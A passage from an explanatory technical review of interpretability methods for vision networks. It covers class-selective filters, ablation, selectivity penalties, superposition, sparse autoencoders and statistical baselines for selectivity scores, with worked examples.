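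A step-by-step search can still fail to find substitutes, because at the first step neither A nor B appears to matter. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) avoids the problem by considering many combinations of removed units. A mask *m* records which units are on and which are off. If every mask is equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(*m* | task, correct) ∝ P(correct | task, *m*),

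so masks under which the network performs well receive high probability. The importance of a unit is 1 minus the entropy of its on/off state in this distribution. If the network succeeds only when the unit is on, the entropy is 0 and the importance is 1. If the unit makes no difference, it is on half the time, the entropy is 1 bit and the importance is 0.

For the two dog filters, three of the four masks work: both on, only A on, and only B on. Each filter is on in two of the three, so its entropy is 0.92 bits and its importance is 0.08, which is still low but no longer zero. The full distribution over masks is more useful than these single-filter scores because the two filters are never both off in it, which shows that they are substitutes.

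A layer with 256 filters has 2²⁵⁶ possible masks, so an experimenter can test only a sample. Most random masks also switch off about half the layer, which takes the network much further from normal operation than switching off one filter.

### Training networks without selective units

All these methods test a network that has already learned to work with its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs to learn such units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

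loss = classification loss − *α* × *μ*_SI.

Here *μ*_SI is the selectivity index averaged first over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative *α* penalises selectivity, a positive *α* rewards it, and *α* = 0 gives ordinary training.

The main tests used an 18-layer network and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20 training runs for each setting.

| *α* | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
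|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | Not significantly different from *α* = 0 |

A moderate penalty on selectivity raised accuracy by two points, and the network could lose about two-thirds of its selectivity without becoming less accurate. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at *α* = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

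In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty did not improve accuracy but reduced it only slightly. In a 20-layer network, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of two points. In a network similar to VGG16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point. They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to classify images well.

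However, a network could partly satisfy a penalty on the index without losing any class information. The example filter from earlier, with mean responses of 12 to dogs and 4 to everything else, has an index of 0.5. If training raises all its responses by 8, the means become 20 and 12 and the index falls to 0.25. The filter still separates dogs just as well, and the next layer can cancel the shift by adjusting its constants. Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty also lowered a second measure of selectivity, so such shifts probably aren't the whole explanation.

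The network could also spread selectivity over several units. Suppose two units respond to dogs with 5 and 4, and to cats with 4 and 5. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.11, but subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a rectifier then sets the response to cats to 0. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest possible selectivity. Across the whole network, stronger penalties lowered this maximum as well, which suggests that the networks had lost selectivity rather than just moved it.

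In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was much the same whatever the penalty. This exception matters here because conv5 is the last convolutional layer of its network. Near the output, the penalised networks may well have kept the same class information but spread it over combinations of units. If so, the experiment shows that a network can work without class-selective units in such a layer, but not whether an ordinarily trained detector, which does have them, relies on them.

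### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied how selectivity changes during training to explain why ordinary training produces so many selective units if networks can manage without them. They followed a 50-layer network through 90 epochs (full passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply within the first epoch in all four of the network's successive blocks of convolutional layers. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

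Ranadive and colleagues removed units step by step, starting with the most selective or in random order. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing random ones in the first three blocks of the trained network, but more in the last block. They describe both results as consistent with Morcos and colleagues, although that earlier work found no relationship in later layers between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it. Redundancy could explain the difference. Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time, so similar units may have substituted for it, whereas removing many selective units together also removes their substitutes.

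Removing selective units from the first and third blocks did more harm in the early epochs than later, although removing random units did more harm at every stage. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network takes a shortcut early in training. Its early and late layers respond very similarly at that stage, so the later layers may simply pass on crude class information from the earlier ones.

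To test whether the early rise in selectivity matters, they applied Leavitt and Morcos' penalty to the first three blocks with *α* = −20. With the penalty in place from the start, accuracy was much lower and never recovered. When they introduced it after one to five epochs, the network was almost as accurate as without it. They conclude that the early appearance of selective units is critical to successful training.

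Another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. When they applied the penalty from the start but switched it off after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. Suppressing the early rise therefore only delayed learning, and the lasting damage came from keeping the penalty on throughout training.

The penalty is also very large, adding 7 to the loss at a mean selectivity of 0.35. That is about the classification loss (6.9) of an untrained network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes. A term of that size could disrupt the first epoch whatever it penalised, so an equally large penalty on an unrelated property would be a useful control. With *α* = −1, the setting that helped most on Tiny ImageNet, the timing of the penalty's introduction made little difference.

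Ranadive and colleagues left the last block out of the penalty because they thought its selectivity was important for the network's decisions. That block is the closest counterpart to conv5 in their network, and the only one in which removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones.

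## What a selectivity score shows about the representation

A high selectivity score for dogs doesn't establish that a filter represents dogs, because the score doesn't identify what in the image caused the filter's responses. The layer may also contain information about dogs even if no filter scores highly, because the score doesn't account for what other filters add.

### From separating a class to representing it

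A selectivity score shows only that a filter responds differently to regions labelled "dog" than to the rest. This difference can arise because the filter responds to a part (a muzzle), a texture (fur) or a background, as the context filters do. For the filter to represent dogs, its response must follow the presence of a dog even when the pose, the background and the other objects in the test change.

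The selectivity score also depends on the choice of test classes. Suppose a filter responds to fur in the same way for cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep, and outputs zero for everything else. Each of these animals makes up 3% of the regions.

| Regions in the test | AUC for dogs |
|---|---|
| All twenty PASCAL classes | 0.94 |
| Dogs and the fifteen classes without fur | 1.00 |
| The five furry animals only | 0.50 |

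The filter is the same in every row, but it could score as a perfect dog detector or a useless one depending on which classes are on the list.

A longer list of labels helps. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested each unit against 1,197 concepts. If a unit passed for several, it received only the label with the greatest overlap, and a concept missing from the collection could not be a label. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". For each unit, both descriptions may fit the same images.

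*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, also tracked units during training. One unit detected roads before it detected cars, and another detected roads before it detected aeroplanes. While it still detected roads, the first unit might already have separated boxes around cars from boxes around sofas, because a car's box usually includes some road.

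People's judgements of what units represent also vary with the method. For the scene network, raters saw the image patches that most activated each conv5 unit and agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. The descriptions named objects for 114 units, textures for 23, scenes for 21, parts for 16, colours for 12 and materials for 8.

Gale and colleagues got a very different result with an AlexNet trained on objects. They showed volunteers synthetic images that strongly activated a unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 11 of the 256 conv5 units (4.3%). For those 11 units, the object that people named matched the class of the most activating photograph in about a third of cases, and never matched the class with the highest CCMAS. The gap between 114 units and 11 shows how much "represents an object" depends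 on the test, but not which count is closer to the truth, because the two studies used different networks, images and questions.

Gale and colleagues interpret their results more cautiously, suggesting that some units respond strongly to unknown features that are weakly correlated with a class. On this view, the butterfly unit in fc6 responds to something that is more common in photographs of Monarch butterflies than in others, but nobody has established what it is.

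### When no single filter separates the class

The second conclusion fails even in a layer with two filters. Let *c* be 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else. Let *z* be another property that varies between regions, such as the direction an object faces, with a Gaussian distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The filters respond as follows:

*A* = 5 + *c*/2 + *z*

*B* = 5 + *c*/2 − *z*

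Four regions might look like this:

| Region | *z* | *A* | *B* | *A* + *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Dog 2 | −1.4 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 11 |
| Bus | 1.9 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Sofa | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

For each filter, the mean response to dogs is only 0.5 higher than the mean response to everything else, and *z* varies much more than that. The AUC is Φ(0.5/√(2² + 2²)) = 0.57, and the decision error *Q* is 0.90, where chance is 1. But adding the filters' responses cancels *z* and leaves 10 + *c*, so a threshold of 10.5 on the sum separates dogs from everything else without error.

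(A rectifier would spoil this slightly. When *z* is beyond ±5, one of the responses to a non-dog would be negative, and the rectifier would raise it to 0. About 0.6% of non-dogs would then exceed the threshold.)

Xu and colleagues' first step, ranking filters individually, would discard both *A* and *B*.

The example is artificial, but neuroscientists have found similar codes in brains. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews recordings in which neurons with no clear preference often carried a lot of information about the task, especially when researchers analysed them as a population. Conv5 may use a similar code, since a classifier needs many of its filters to recognise most PASCAL classes.

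A classifier trained on all the filters is a better test of whether a layer encodes a class than a single filter's selectivity score, though a linear classifier can also miss information. If two filters both fire or both stay silent for dogs, while exactly one of them fires for other objects, no weighted sum of the two separates the dogs, but the rule "both or neither" does. The pixels of a photograph also contain everything needed to recognise a dog, so saying that a layer encodes dogs is informative only if one also states how the class is read out, for instance with a linear classifier.

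### Are single filters special?

Each region can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per filter. A weighted sum of filters, such as *A* + *B*, then corresponds to a direction in that space. Scoring filters one at a time makes most sense if the axes are more meaningful than other directions.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found no sign that individual units are more meaningful than random combinations of units. They computed randomly weighted sums of a layer's responses and looked at the held-out images with the highest sums. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, these images seemed to have as much in common as the images that most activated a single unit. For example, one set of random weights gave the highest sums to digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the information lies in the space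 as a whole and not in individual units.

The finding that random directions look meaningful was judged by eye from a few top images, with no score computed. Random directions can also be expected to look meaningful if a layer places similar images close together, because the images farthest out in almost any direction will then tend to come from the same few groups.

Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with scores. They randomly rotated the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, as Zhou and colleagues later did in their ablation control. They then counted the distinct concepts that had an IoU above 0.04 with at least one axis. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. With partial rotations, the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased.

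Single-axis scores can fall so far because a random rotation gives any one filter little weight in a new axis, typically 1/√256, or 1/16. Suppose that one filter separates dogs with a *d*′ of 4, that no other filter carries information about dogs, and that all the filters vary independently by the same amount. The filter's AUC is 0.998. A typical new axis has a *d*′ of 4/16 = 0.25 and an AUC of 0.57, the same as filters *A* and *B*.

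The rotation loses no information, because undoing it before the next layer gives the same output. In the longer version of the study, the researchers also tested whether a network could learn from rotated responses without undoing the rotation, by keeping the convolutional layers fixed and retraining the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about equally well whether or not its single filters match recognisable concepts.

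The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the longer version, the top images for some rotated axes, including one for heads, looked highly consistent, but those axes overlapped less with the concept over the whole dataset. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, which don't show this difference.

Training may favour features that line up with single filters, because a rectifier acts on each filter separately and rotating the responses before the rectifier changes what the network computes. Bau and colleagues found far fewer matches in a network with batch normalisation, and they suspect that this normalisation makes it easier for the filter axes to rotate during training. CaffeNet has no batch normalisation, so its conv5 filters may be more worth scoring individually than those of many later networks.

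Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that more capable vision models are not necessarily more interpretable. Their experiment, described in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), tested 720 units, 80 from each of nine models. Participants saw images that activated a unit most and least, then had to say which of two new images also activated it strongly.

### Polysemantic filters and superposition

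A polysemantic unit responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes an fc6 unit whose preferred image is a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Bau and colleagues show a unit in another network, GoogLeNet, that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Jets and white ellipsoids may have something in common, since many jets are pale and rounded. A unit that looks polysemantic may therefore be responding to a single feature that nobody has recognised.

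One explanation is superposition, in which features share units, as in the "social security" neurons. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units. For example, a network could represent six classes with four filters by assigning each class a different pair of filters.

| Class | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
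| Sofa | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sheep | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Train | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Filter 1 responds equally to dogs, buses and sofas. If the six classes are equally common, its AUC for dogs is 0.8, and only a third of the regions that activate it are dogs. But the responses of filters 1 and 2 add up to 2 for dogs and at most 1 for every other class. The next layer can subtract 1 from this sum and apply a rectifier, which leaves 1 for dogs and 0 for the rest. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also attributes networks' ability to handle overlapping features to nonlinear steps like this one.

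This arrangement causes errors when classes occur together. A dog and a train in the same region activate all four filters, and the network then detects all six classes. The arrangement works only if most features are absent most of the time. The problem would be visible in whole photographs but not in regions drawn around one object.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as combinations of units, an obvious response is to look for the combinations and score those instead. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which turns a layer's responses **v** into a mostly zero list **a** and then reconstructs **v** from it:

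**a** = ReLU(**W**ₑ(**v** − **b**)), **v̂** = **W**𝒹**a** + **b**.

In the simplest version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖**v** − **v̂**‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the values in **a**. The penalty leads the autoencoder to represent each image with few active units. For the table above, the solution with the lowest loss would probably have six units, one for each pair of filters, each responding to one class.

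Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their monosemanticity score (MS) rates each unit without using class labels. A separate image model turns each image into a vector, and the similarity *s* of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The MS is the weighted average of *s* over all pairs of images. Each pair has weight *a*ₙ*a*ₘ, where *a*ₙ and *a*ₘ are the unit's responses to the two images, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A unit scores highly if the images that activate it resemble each other.

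In CLIP's last layer, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best unit in an autoencoder with the same number of units scored 0.82, and about 90% of the autoencoder's units scored higher than the original ones. This improvement therefore can't come from having more units to choose from.

Pach and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of top images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons, and in 93.5% when the two scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9. But participants saw only each unit's top 16 images, which, like other top-image displays, don't show what activates the unit more weakly.

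The printed formula also needs correction. It divides the weighted sum by the number of image pairs, so a unit that fires on 1% of images could score at most 0.0001. The published scores near 1 make sense only if the program divides by the total weight. With that change, a unit that fires on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. MS therefore measures how similar the images that activate a unit are, not how much of a class the unit covers, so a unit could have a high MS for parrots and still fail to fire on most parrot images.

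*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that MS depends strongly on the model used to compare images. Some models give even unrelated images similar vectors, which inflates every unit's score.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares MS with other scores for three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three image collections. One of the other scores tests whether a description of a unit predicts its responses. A language model reads captions of image patches from five images that strongly activate the unit and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the unit's response to each patch of ten more images, five that strongly activate the unit and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses.

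Average scores on this test ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations, although the autoencoders reconstructed the original responses well. The scores did not correlate highly with MS or any of the usual technical measures. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single label-free score is enough to establish that a unit is interpretable. However, they correlated averages for whole autoencoders, so two scores could still rank the units within one autoencoder similarly.

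Their MS values also follow a pattern they don't discuss. For all nine pairings of vision model and image collection, average MS was lowest for the autoencoder with the fewest active units and highest for the one with the most. Pach and colleagues instead found higher scores for sparser autoencoders. One possible cause is that dividing by the number of pairs lowers the score of any unit that rarely fires.

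Concept labels would settle some questions about what a unit represents, and *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses them. But an autoencoder unit that separates dogs from nineteen other classes may still be responding to fur. Claiming that a learned direction represents a class, rather than just separates it from others, requires the same further evidence as it does for a filter.

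### Untrained networks as a baseline

A network can contain class-selective units before training. Baek and colleagues reported in 2021 that face-selective units appear in untrained networks. This can happen because faces share a layout of light and dark areas, and some filters with random weights will happen to respond to that layout more than to other patterns.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, discuss methods meant to highlight the parts of an image responsible for a network's decision. Several of those methods failed the same check, producing almost identical highlights after experimenters replaced the network's weights with random ones or trained it on shuffled labels. Leavitt and Morcos ask for a similar baseline for selective units, an estimate of how many would exist by chance.

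For detectors, the experimenter could give CaffeNet random weights and compute GCM, AP and CPM on the same boxes. Any class preference in that network must come from its architecture, the sizes of the boxes or simple visual differences between classes. The trained filters' scores are evidence of learning only to the extent that they exceed the random network's scores.

Bau and colleagues' results suggest that training adds a great deal of selectivity. In their scene network, units that matched objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs at 256 images per step. However, their criterion requires overlap with labelled pixels, and a more lenient score might find selective units earlier.

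A trained layer can be compared with an untrained network, to measure how much selectivity exists without learning, or with a random rotation of the same layer, to measure how selective random mixtures of its learned filters are. Bau and colleagues' rotated layer still matched about a fifth as many concepts as the original, so a few matches in a trained layer are not evidence that its single filters are more selective than random mixtures of them.

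### The best of 5,120 scores

Scoring 256 filters on twenty classes produces 5,120 scores, and the highest would look better than chance even if every filter produced pure noise.

In a test with 10,000 regions, including 200 from each scored class, the AUC of a noise filter has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.021. The best of 5,120 independent noise scores is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.575. This is slightly higher than the AUC of filters *A* and *B*, which together separate dogs perfectly. With only 20 regions per class, the best noise score would be about 0.73.

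Chance on this scale can't explain the earlier example filter's AUC of 0.945. Chance matters more for rare classes, for filters near a cut-off and for comparisons between layers of different widths. A maximum score can be misleading. As Pach and colleagues widened their autoencoder, its best MS tended to rise and reached 1.00 at 64 times the original width. Yet scores across all the units improved only up to four times the original width, then fell below those of the narrowest autoencoder.

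Testing on held-out data removes the bias introduced by choosing the filter or searching for the best threshold. On photographs not used to choose the filter, a noise filter's AUC returns to about 0.5. The split should keep all boxes from one photograph together, because they share lighting and background.

Shuffling the class labels measures the bias from picking the highest of 5,120 scores. The experimenter randomly reassigns the labels among the regions, recomputes all the scores and records the highest. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of best scores expected by chance and automatically accounts for similarity between filters. Chiaburu and colleagues ran a related check by shuffling the captions of image patches. Their prediction score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the original score depended on what the patches showed.

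Other units in the same network can serve as the comparison for a claim that certain units are unusual. Dravid and colleagues compared neurons that recur across models with random samples of 100 other neurons, in five trials.

Shuffling the test labels doesn't reveal the bias from box size, because it also breaks the link between "bus" and large boxes. Scoring an untrained network on the original labels preserves that link. If the untrained network's best filter separates buses as well as the trained network's does, the score is not evidence that the trained filter has learned anything about buses.
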